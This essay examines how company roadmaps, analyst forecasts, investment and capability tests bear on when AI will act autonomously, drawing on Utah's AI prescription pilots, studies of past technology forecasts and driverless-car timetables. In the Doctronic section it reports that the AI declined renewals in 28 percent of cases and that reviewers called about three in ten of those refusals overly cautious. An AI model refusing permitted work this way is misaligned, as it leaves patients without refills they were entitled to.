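# Company Roadmaps, Market Forecasts and Investment as Evidence About Future AI Autonomy

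## What is being forecast and what counts as evidence

A forecast of AI autonomy is a prediction of when and how widely AI systems will act with little human supervision. Most concern agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools or software to reach a goal, such as repairing a program, booking travel or renewing a prescription. People who assess AI risks need these forecasts because a mistake can do more damage when nobody checks the work before it takes effect, and because lawmakers, insurers and safety teams need time to prepare.

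AI companies publish plans, analyst firms project sales, investors commit very large sums and researchers measure what models can do. How much a reader can learn about autonomy from these sources depends on exactly what the forecaster predicted and whether the same evidence would have appeared if the prediction were false.

### Four events that forecasts run together

The forecast "AI will handle routine prescriptions by 2027" could come true in several ways. A model could match doctors' decisions on a set of test cases, a company could start selling a product, many people could use it, or patients and regulators could let the system act without a doctor approving each prescription. Only the last is autonomous deployment, meaning real use in which an AI system acts without a person approving each step. A forecaster who predicts that permission from a passed test overlooks most of the steps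 between them.

A pilot in Utah shows how much the four can differ. Doctronic, a New York startup, built an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In an early test, the system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99 percent of cases, which impressed the state's commerce department, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The state launched the pilot in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The official press release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), uses the word "autonomous", but autonomy was planned for later phases. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to a status note in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI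 Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Seven months into the partnership, co-founder Matt Pavelle said there were "still humans in the loop, doctors in the loop", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Use was also modest. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project showing that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Even those refills may have been supervised, given the rules of the first phase.

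The AI scored lower in the pilot than in the test, where it scored 99 percent. Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended in the pilot's first five months, or 97 percent counting cases where only the second of two reviewers agreed. The AI declined to recommend renewal in 28 percent of cases, and reviewers called roughly three in ten of those refusals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so some of the drop may reflect different patients or stricter reviewers.

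Meanwhile, the state made it harder for the pilot to advance. At first the pilot had to fill 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, plus state approval, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the program's immediate suspension. Nobody could have predicted the stricter requirements or the board's request from a test score.

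### Permission by stages: the acne pilot

After allowing AI to renew doctors' prescriptions, Utah approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, Bruce (2026) reported on October 5 in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. An adult fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles with a phone, and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

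Supervision loosens as the pilot goes on, according to the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For up to 500 more patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has handed to a person. The state describes the same frequencies, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

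To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time, cause no serious adverse events and miss no "hard stop", a rule that forces it to block a case or pass it to a human. The company also needs the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. With a start on October 5, the AI could not have prescribed on its own before November 2, and sampling cannot replace full review before December 28. The Utah Office of AI Policy says pilots move forward "on evidence, not on schedule", so these are only the earliest possible dates.

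A forecast that "AI will prescribe medicine without a doctor's approval in 2026" could come true in Utah for adults with mild acne who need a cream. The system is not allowed to prescribe oral drugs or treat pregnant patients. Every prescription is still issued under a physician's license, and a severe adverse event returns the whole pilot to full review. The state also cannot settle questions of federal law. In comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the product is a medical device that needs federal clearance first.

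The staging also has a statistical reason. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be nearly 3 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 500 patients and no such event, the upper limit falls to about 6 in 1,000. A regulator who wants to rule out rarer harms has to watch many more patients, which is one reason permission tends to come later than a good test result.

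### Four kinds of evidence

A roadmap is a company's stated plan for what it will build or release, and when. Executives write it for investors, customers, possible recruits and, increasingly, governments. They have reason to be optimistic, because an ambitious date attracts money and staff immediately. If the company misses the date, it usually loses only some credibility, since a roadmap is seldom a contract. A roadmap is still worth reading because the company controls part of the outcome and knows things outsiders do not, such as how its unreleased models perform.

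Market forecasts project sales, adoption or spending for a technology. Analyst firms such as Gartner sell them to businesses deciding what to buy, and vendors like to quote the larger numbers in their sales pitches. An analyst faces few consequences for a bad forecast that runs five or ten years out, because by the time the year arrives the firm has revised the figure several times and may have changed the definition of the category it measured.

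Investment differs from roadmaps and market forecasts in that nobody invests to inform forecasters. Companies direct capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, to where they expect a return, and they lose money if they are wrong. But they are betting on revenue, and a data center running chatbots whose every answer a person reads and approves can earn its owners as much as one running unsupervised agents. It also matters whose money is invested, because a fund manager may be more likely to keep their job after losing money along with everyone else than after sitting out a boom.

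Capability tests, also called benchmarks or evaluations, measure what a model can do on set tasks under controlled conditions. AI companies, universities, independent evaluators and government institutes run them for developers, buyers and officials who must judge a model's dangers. A company gains from a high score and can choose which scores to publish. An independent evaluator has more to lose from a careless result, since others can often rerun the test and find the mistake. The tests' main weakness is that the set tasks differ from the actual job, as Doctronic's numbers suggest.

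Capability tests concern what a model can do, roadmaps mostly concern what a company will sell, and market forecasts and investment concern how much people will buy and use. None of these measures whether AI has permission to act autonomously, for which the direct evidence is regulators' agreements, insurers' terms, and how often users switch off the approval step.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

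The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an observer gives a company a 20 percent chance of being able to deliver a working agent within a year, and the company then announces that it will. Suppose also that a company that could deliver would make this announcement 95 percent of the time, and one that could not would make it 90 percent of the time, because it also wants investment and press coverage. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. To update, the observer converts 20 percent to odds of 0.25 to 1 and multiplies by the ratio. The result is 0.264 to 1, or 20.9 percent, so the announcement raises the estimate by less than one percentage point.

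Silence would have been more informative. A company that could deliver stays silent 5 percent of the time in this example and one that could not stays silent 10 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.5, which cuts the estimate to about 11 percent. For comparison, an action eight times as probable from a company that can deliver as from one that cannot would raise it to 67 percent. (Combining several pieces of evidence takes more care, because they often share a source.)

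Economists call a costless, non-binding message cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver, where the receiver's action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose a product's readiness is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The audience wants an accurate estimate, the company wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high, and each side's loss is the square of the estimate's distance from what it wants. The audience cannot trust an exact figure, because the company would exaggerate it. At most two messages can be credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which the audience takes to mean 0.15 and 0.65 on average. The cutoff is 0.3 because a company at that point wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both averages, so it gains nothing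 by switching messages. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message carries any information. A roadmap may therefore be credible about whether a product is near or distant but give no useful information about the month it will arrive.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an action is better evidence than a statement. In Spence's model, education can distinguish able workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided that less able workers find it harder or more expensive to acquire. Expense alone is therefore not enough. A huge data center is a weak sign of autonomy if a company without working agents would build it too. A better candidate is the clause in Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability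 for harm that the AI's outputs cause. A company that expected many errors would find this clause more expensive than one that expected few, though insurance reduces the difference. Doctronic's terms, by contrast, cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the medical researchers whom Nonalgorithmic cites.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. For example, "Utah will have autonomous AI prescription renewals by February 2026" was true if an official announcement is enough, given the January press release, but false if a renewal must reach a pharmacy without a clinician approving it first, since the pilot was still in its first phase. Without a stated rule, forecasters and their critics can each pick the reading that suits them afterwards.

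The simplest measure for dated promises is the delay ratio, which is the time an event actually took divided by the time the forecaster gave it. Suppose a company says in January 2020 that it will launch a service in January 2022, and launches it in January 2025. It allowed two years and took five, so the ratio is 5 / 2 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time. An event that has not happened yet has no final ratio. If the same service had still been missing in January 2026, we would know only that the ratio would exceed 3. Averaging only the finished cases therefore leaves out the worst delays and the promises that nobody ever kept. Short deadlines also distort the ratio. A product promised in one month and delivered in three has a ratio of 3, although it was only two months late.

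Forecasts stated as probabilities can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Company roadmaps almost never state a probability, so the Brier score rarely applies to them, and a reader cannot tell whether a missed date was a confident prediction or a hopeful target.

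## How earlier technology market forecasts turned out

Lists of famous failures are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts usually are, because people remember a forecast that was wrong by a factor of a hundred better than the many that were wrong by a fifth. A few researchers have taken whole collections of old forecasts and scored every one they could check. They found success rates from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that spread seems to come from what each study counts as a success.

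### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the whole list. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently graded each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and an item counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

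About 45 percent of the items passed. The rate was about 80 percent in computers and communications, and no higher than 50 percent in any other field. The panel rated the business use of computers and home reception of satellite broadcasts highly, and rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives very low. The panelists differed a lot in how many items they passed, partly because some items were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

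Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, and they listed 25 less likely innovations separately, with odds as high as 5 to 1 in favor. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 innovations a chance above 83 percent, though he allows that they may have meant something weaker. If they had given every item a 90 percent chance and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50 percent chance.

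Forecasters who grade themselves report better results. On the blog Andy Hinesight, a futurist puts his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67 percent and cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim of 78 percent. The analyst firm Nucleus Research, in its *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, gives itself 94.2 percent on 120 predictions and complains that it has never seen a track record from its larger rivals Gartner, IDC or Forrester. A high score can also come from easy predictions. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 percent, noting that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones.

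### Scoring the date

Albright's panel asked whether an innovation had arrived by a deadline 33 years away. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a harder test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. The event had to happen near the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30 percent of the forecast's length in either direction. An event predicted for ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late, a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

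Fye and colleagues examined 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). About 38 percent of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of the longer ones, according to figures cited by Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Of the nine forecast attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting dates. Expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events happened at some point, but experts were worse at predicting when they would happen. Much earlier, Armstrong and Grohman forecast US air travel from 1963 to 1968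 with three models in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, and also found support for objective methods over subjective ones.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same 30 percent rule to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to energy. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435. Of the technology forecasts, 37 percent succeeded, well above the 14 percent in the earlier study. The length of the forecast made little difference, with success rates of 34 percent for forecasts of exactly ten years and 37 percent for those of more than twenty. The 30 percent rule may partly explain why longer forecasts did as well, since it gives a thirty-year forecast nine years of leeway on each side.

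The choice of documents matters at least as much. In Mullins's data, 68 percent of the checked forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded, compared with 16 percent in a 1964 RAND Corporation study. Almost all of the expert-opinion forecasts came from the RAND study, so the poor result for expert opinion may reflect only that study. In *The Year 2000*, 12 of 32 forecasts were right, which is not far from Albright's figure.

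Mullins also compares the forecasts with random guesses, which would succeed 21 percent of the time if the guessed dates were spread evenly from 1 to 36 years ahead and the event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but the test doesn't support this because it could only detect methods that were worse than guessing. Trend extrapolation clearly did better, succeeding 49 percent of the time. Expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

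### Scoring whether the thing exists

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, report by far the highest accuracy. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five works written around the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each grading only those in fields they knew. The average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. This difference fits Albright's finding about computers.

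A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in any technologically developed country had built the system and either qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require use in real missions, because that depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. Under this standard, most graders accepted "a tank will operate unmanned" as true, which does not show whether any army trusts such a tank in battle. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. With the same data, they could report 81 percent accuracy by counting every statement at least half true, or 89 percent by counting statements that had pointed to a promising direction for research.

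Passing Kott and Perconti's test does not show that a technology has been deployed autonomously. The AI that renews prescriptions in Utah would have passed on the first day of its pilot, when a clinician still had to authorize every request.

Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned Mullins's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives seven reasons in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for thinking that such studies teach very little. Many forecasts are too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 about a central data store "with wide access", which could be true of several decades depending on how many people count as wide access. Others are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters rarely attach probabilities, and there is usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with (he finds the random guesses in Fye's and Mullins's work unconvincing).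 Most forecasters had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. None of the studies can show what caused one forecast to do better than another, and it is hard to know whether the old forecasts resemble the ones people need today.

These objections count most against the exact percentages. Two findings hold up fairly well because separate groups reached them using different scoring rules. Forecasters do better in computing than in most other fields, and they do much better when a forecast counts as correct as long as the thing it predicted exists.

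### Five commercial forecasts

The market forecasts that businesses buy usually predict quantities, so a natural way to score them is to divide the outcome by the forecast. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too high. The five forecasts below are well known because they missed, so they can be used to study how forecasts fail but not to estimate how often.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome / forecast |
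|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2000: business-to-business e-commerce in North America in 2004 | about $2.8 trillion | about $1.8 trillion (US only, broad count) | about 0.6 |
| IDC, 2011: Windows Phone's share of smartphones in 2015 | 20.9% | under 1% (late 2016) | under 0.05 |
| Cisco, 2011: connected devices in 2020 | 50 billion | about 22 billion | 0.44 |
| International Energy Agency, 2010: solar capacity in 2020 | 200 gigawatts | about 760 gigawatts | 3.8 |
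| AT&T, by 1981: US cellular subscribers in 2000 | 900,000 | 109 million | 121 |

Gartner forecast that businesses worldwide would sell each other $7.29 trillion of goods and services online in 2004. Information Age's *The Tech Sector Analysts* lists this under "dodgy forecasts", beside a $4.4 trillion forecast from the firm Giga and the US gross domestic product for 2001, $10.1 trillion. The comparison with GDP is unfair because Gartner's number covered the whole world and counted the full price of a part each time it was sold, whereas GDP counts only the value added at each step. A better check is to compare the North American portion of the forecast with the US Census Bureau's count for 2004. Even that count makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it includes orders sent over private networks that companies had used since before the web.

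In March 2011, IDC forecast that Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS, which it put at 15.3 percent of the market. Nokia, then the largest phone maker, had chosen Windows Phone for its smartphones a few weeks earlier, but its customers bought other phones instead. Tech Monitor, which says IDC expected Windows Phone to overtake iOS by 2016, reports that Windows Phone had less than 1 percent of the market in the last quarter of that year.

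In a white paper of April 2011, Cisco predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Cisco sells networking equipment, so it had an interest in a high forecast. Its later report counted 18.4 billion devices in 2018 and projected 29.3 billion for 2023. Steady growth between those figures gives about 22 billion in 2020.

The International Energy Agency's *Technology Roadmap: Solar Photovoltaic Energy* (2010) estimated that the world could reach 200 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020 with strong government support. One would expect an estimate based on that condition to be high, but the world passed 200 gigawatts in 2015. Panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, and the lower prices attracted more buyers, which led to more factories.

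Accounts of a forecast that there would be only 900,000 cell phone subscribers in 2000 differ on who made it and what it covered. In the usual version, the consultancy McKinsey gave AT&T the forecast in about 1980, and AT&T stayed out of the business. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says the number was for the United States, while So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* says it was for the world. According to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, McCaw, a cable company that later moved into cellular, found the number in 1981 in projections for the United States that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). McKinsey may have supplied the figure to AT&T, but these accounts do not establish that, so the table credits AT&T.

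Time's *Shocker: In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be in 2000* reports that Motorola projected 207,399 mobile phones in ten large US markets for 2000. By the FCC's count, the whole country had 109 million wireless users that year. Motorola sold mobile phones and had every reason to predict a large market, so a company's interest in a high forecast evidently does not guarantee that it will make one.

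The phone forecast also looks much less wrong when scored by date. AT&T had allowed about nineteen years from 1981 for the market to reach a million subscribers. According to RCR Wireless, the industry passed that number less than four years after its commercial launch in October 1983, or about six years from 1981, which gives a delay ratio of roughly 0.3. The forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of three in time and by a factor of 121 in size. When something grows by a constant percentage each year, a fairly ordinary error in the growth rate compounds into a very large error in the total.

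### Announcements aimed at rivals

Some forecasts are wrong because the people making them want to influence someone. "Vaporware" is the software industry's term for products announced long before they can be delivered. A company may have misjudged how long the work would take, but Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao concluded in *Truth or Consequences* (2001) that some firms intentionally announce early to keep a competitor out of the market. They built a game-theoretic model of the choice and compared it with data on software launches.

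A hypothetical example shows how a product announcement can deter a competitor. A small company would have to spend $40 million to develop a product. It would earn $60 million in revenue if it had the market to itself, but $20 million if a large rival released something similar at about the same time. If the small company puts the probability of that release at *p*, its expected revenue is 60 − 40*p* million dollars, which is less than the development cost when *p* exceeds one half. An announcement that raises the small company's estimate from 40 to 55 percent is therefore enough to make it give up, even though it isn't certain that the rival's product will arrive.

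When a large company announces a new product early, customers may stop buying its current one while they wait. If the company is late too often, people will stop believing its dates. The tactic works best for a firm that has the resources to deliver and has sometimes delivered on time. This makes roadmaps harder for outsiders to judge, because a good record is also the usual reason to trust a date.

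### Roadmaps that make themselves true

A forecast can also come true because it was published. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* treats Moore's law as trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster measures past improvement and projects it forward. But from the 1990s the chip industry was also working to a schedule. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published its first national roadmap in 1992, and an international one followed at the end of the decade.

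The semiconductor roadmap helped companies coordinate their investments. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, wafers and design software, all made by different firms. A firm spends its money too soon if its part is ready two years before the others, and loses its customers if it is two years late. With a shared date, each firm can invest on the expectation that the others will be ready. Chipmakers then tried to beat the roadmap's dates to get ahead of their competitors. The 1994 roadmap put chips with 180-nanometer features in 2001, but manufacturers had them in production in 1999. That took five years instead of the forecast seven, a delay ratio of 5 / 7, or about 0.7.

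Agreeing on a roadmap did not ensure that the industry could meet it. The 2001 edition of the international semiconductor roadmap projected that parts of a processor would run at nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016. Ordinary processors that year ran at around 4 gigahertz, because faster ones produced more heat than was practical to remove.

Albright, as quoted by Kott and Perconti, attributes the good record of forecasts in computing to sustained trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Coordination may have helped sustain those trends later. Either way, the success is hard to transfer to other fields. Firms that sign up to a roadmap can make it come true when they control most of what has to happen. AI companies, chipmakers and data center builders can coordinate on how much computing power to install by a given year, but they cannot control a medical licensing board that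 wants a pilot suspended or an insurer that has yet to see any claims data.

### Which way the errors lean

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. But these comparisons include only events that eventually happened, since the timing error can't be measured otherwise. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 236 described something that eventually happened. The other 187 are missing from the comparison. Some of those were claims about a level or a share in a particular year, for which lateness means little. The rest were too optimistic, and including them would shift the balance toward forecasts that expect too much too soon.

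The economist John Kay sees the same pattern in the Hudson Institute's work. He says Kahn and Wiener's generation had seen rapid change in materials, transport and medicine and projected it forward, but far less happened than they anticipated. The one exception he makes is electronics, where projecting the historic pace would have underestimated progress. The solar and mobile phone forecasts fit that exception, since both technologies improved quickly for decades while their prices fell.

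Commercial forecasters mostly have incentives to predict high. Influencer Relations' *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken* blames high IT forecasts on nudges from vendors and on analysts who ask buyers about their spending plans, which are unreliable. *Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* reports that stock analysts' long-term forecasts of company earnings are also too optimistic and add little predictive power. Some forecasts are still too low. Early in 2009, during the financial crisis, Gartner projected the sharpest decline in PC sales in history, but it later reported the strongest growth in seven years, according to Tech Monitor. Forrester predicted flat advertising spending for 2018, but spending grew by 6.3 percent in Britain and 4.1 percent in the United States. Both firms were looking less than two years ahead and got the direction wrong, perhaps because they gave too much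 weight to recent bad news.

Forecasters are generally better at predicting what will happen than when, and they are worst at predicting how much. In Mullins's data, 56 percent of the predicted events eventually happened, but only about 36 percent of the forecasts came true within the allowed window. For quantities, the five ratios in the table range from under 0.05 to 121. This is partly because analysts measure different things. Software Strategies Blog's *Why Gartner and IDC are $86B apart on 2027 cybersecurity spending* compares Gartner's projection of $276.1 billion with IDC's of $361.9 billion. The two firms' growth rates are within 1.2 percentage points of each other, because most of the gap in totals comes from what each firm includes. Growth rates are therefore easier to compare than totals, although two analysts who agree can still both be wrong.

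The effects of a technology on how people live and work seem to be harder to predict than the technology itself. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a field did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies. Predicting how widely people will let AI act without supervision is closer to predicting effects, because it depends on what customers and regulators will accept. Kay's examples of failures from the 1967 list include the automated grocery store, which engineers could have built but shoppers did not want.

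## Driverless cars: company timetables against actual service

Between 2015 and 2019, several car and technology companies announced dates by which their cars would carry the public with nobody at the wheel. No earlier case more closely resembles today's roadmaps for AI agents, because these companies were also forecasting how much autonomy their own machines would have. Enough time has now passed to check their forecasts against what happened.

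### Six promises

In the table, a promise of robotaxis (self-driving taxis) counts as kept when members of the public can ride with no company employee in the car. General Motors (GM) promised a commercial service, so its entry is measured to when its subsidiary Cruise could charge fares. A promise for a given year is due on December 31 of that year, and promises not yet kept are measured to December 2026.

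| Statement | Promise | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy" in about two years | still promised for customers' cars | over 5.5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | high-volume driverless car in a ride service in 2021 | Ford closed the program in 2022 | none (over 1.9 if still open) |
| Lyft, September 2016 | most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | nowhere near after ten | over 2.0 |
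| GM, November 2017 | large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | fares from June 2022, on a small scale | 2.2 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | self-driving ride service for the public in 2018 | no driver from October 2020 | 3.3 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | robotaxis in 2020 | first rides without an employee in January 2026 | 4.0 |

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave the 2015 estimate in an interview with *Fortune*. Almost eleven years later, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027. In April 2019 Musk told investors he was "very confident" of robotaxis the next year and said there would be over a million of them. Tesla has not yet reached that number. It opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. It began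 removing the monitors in January 2026, but the Austin fleet as a whole did not appear to run without them until August, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, arguably kept its promise. It began selling rides near Phoenix on December 5, 2018 (a delay ratio of 0.9), but with a trained driver behind the wheel. The general public could not ride without one until October 2020. In the same 2018 announcement, Waymo and Jaguar said they would build up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, which could provide a million trips a day. Waymo now provides somewhat more than 70,000 trips a day, about 7 percent of that number.

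Ford's press release, *Ford Targets Fully Autonomous Vehicle for Ride Sharing in 2021*, described a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Late in 2021, Lyft passengers in Miami could ride in self-driving Fords, but with safety drivers. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer made the company's own forecast in the essay *The Third Transportation Revolution*. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024. At its current pace, Waymo provides about 26 million a year. Even if Lyft had arranged all of them, they would make up only about 3 percent of its rides.

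The three completed ratios average about 3.2, but that average leaves out Ford, which gave up, and the oldest Tesla promise, which has the longest delay. The six promises are also closer to one observation of a whole industry being wrong than to six separate observations, because the companies were working on the same technical problem in the same years and had all seen the same encouraging demonstrations.

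### What the money bought

In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a startup that was to build the driving software, and Volkswagen later put in $2.6 billion in cash and assets. In October 2022 Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and Argo closed without opening a driverless service to the public. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Lyft had sold its self-driving unit to Toyota for $550 million in 2021.

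GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise after buying it in 2016. Cruise offered paid driverless rides in San Francisco for about 16 months, at first with some 30 cars that ran only at night. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

Waymo has the largest service in the United States and still depends on outside money. It raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

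Spending did not predict which of these companies would last. Cruise was among the biggest spenders in 2019, but it did not last. Money was probably necessary, since every company that offered the public a driverless service spent billions.

### Service at the end of 2026

Hong counts 15 US cities with Waymo service, while Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gives 13 operating areas. The counts probably differ because of how neighboring cities are grouped. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025 and now provides more than half a million a week, all with no employee in the car. It tends to open service to the public in stages. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, it carried hundreds of thousands of riders before opening the service to anyone with the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

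According to Hong, Waymo operated in six metropolitan areas when it announced its February funding, and it planned to use the money to open in over 20 more cities by the end of the year. By late October it had added about nine. Companies still miss their timetables for driverless cars even when the technology works and they only have to extend it to new places.

People still help the cars remotely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) compiles state data showing 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter and 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote staff assisted a car. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The cars drove almost half their miles without a passenger. Waymo reported 201 collisions, including any minor contact, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data.

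After Tesla's December shareholder meeting, 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* that the company's service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida. In the first seven, the cars run with no safety monitor on board, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Musk said at the meeting that staff still move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

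The size of Tesla's service is harder to establish because the company's headline figure is miles, and it has not published a matching count of paid rides. Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and about 2 million by the end of September (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Going from 2 million to 10 million in nine weeks would require growth of about 20 percent a week, which is possible, since Tesla had reported double-digit weekly growth. But *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) points out that the new figure may include supervised driving. By comparison, Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles.

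### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public measure of self-driving ability in those years came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Every company testing there with a safety driver had to file a yearly list of disengagements, which were occasions when the self-driving system failed and handed over control, or when safety required the driver to take it. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

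| Miles per disengagement | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 | 7,965 |
| Cruise | 12,221 | 41,719 |
| Baidu | 18,050 | – |
| AutoX | 10,684 | 50,108 |

The Chinese company Baidu reported the most test miles per human takeover in California in 2019, and the startup AutoX did in 2021. Neither later opened a driverless service to the public in the state. Waymo's figure was worse in 2021 than in 2019, although in between it had become the first company to offer the public rides without a driver. It had moved much of its testing to the busy streets of San Francisco, where cars meet more difficult situations per mile. Cruise's figure was five times as good as Waymo's in 2021, but Cruise lost its permits two years later.

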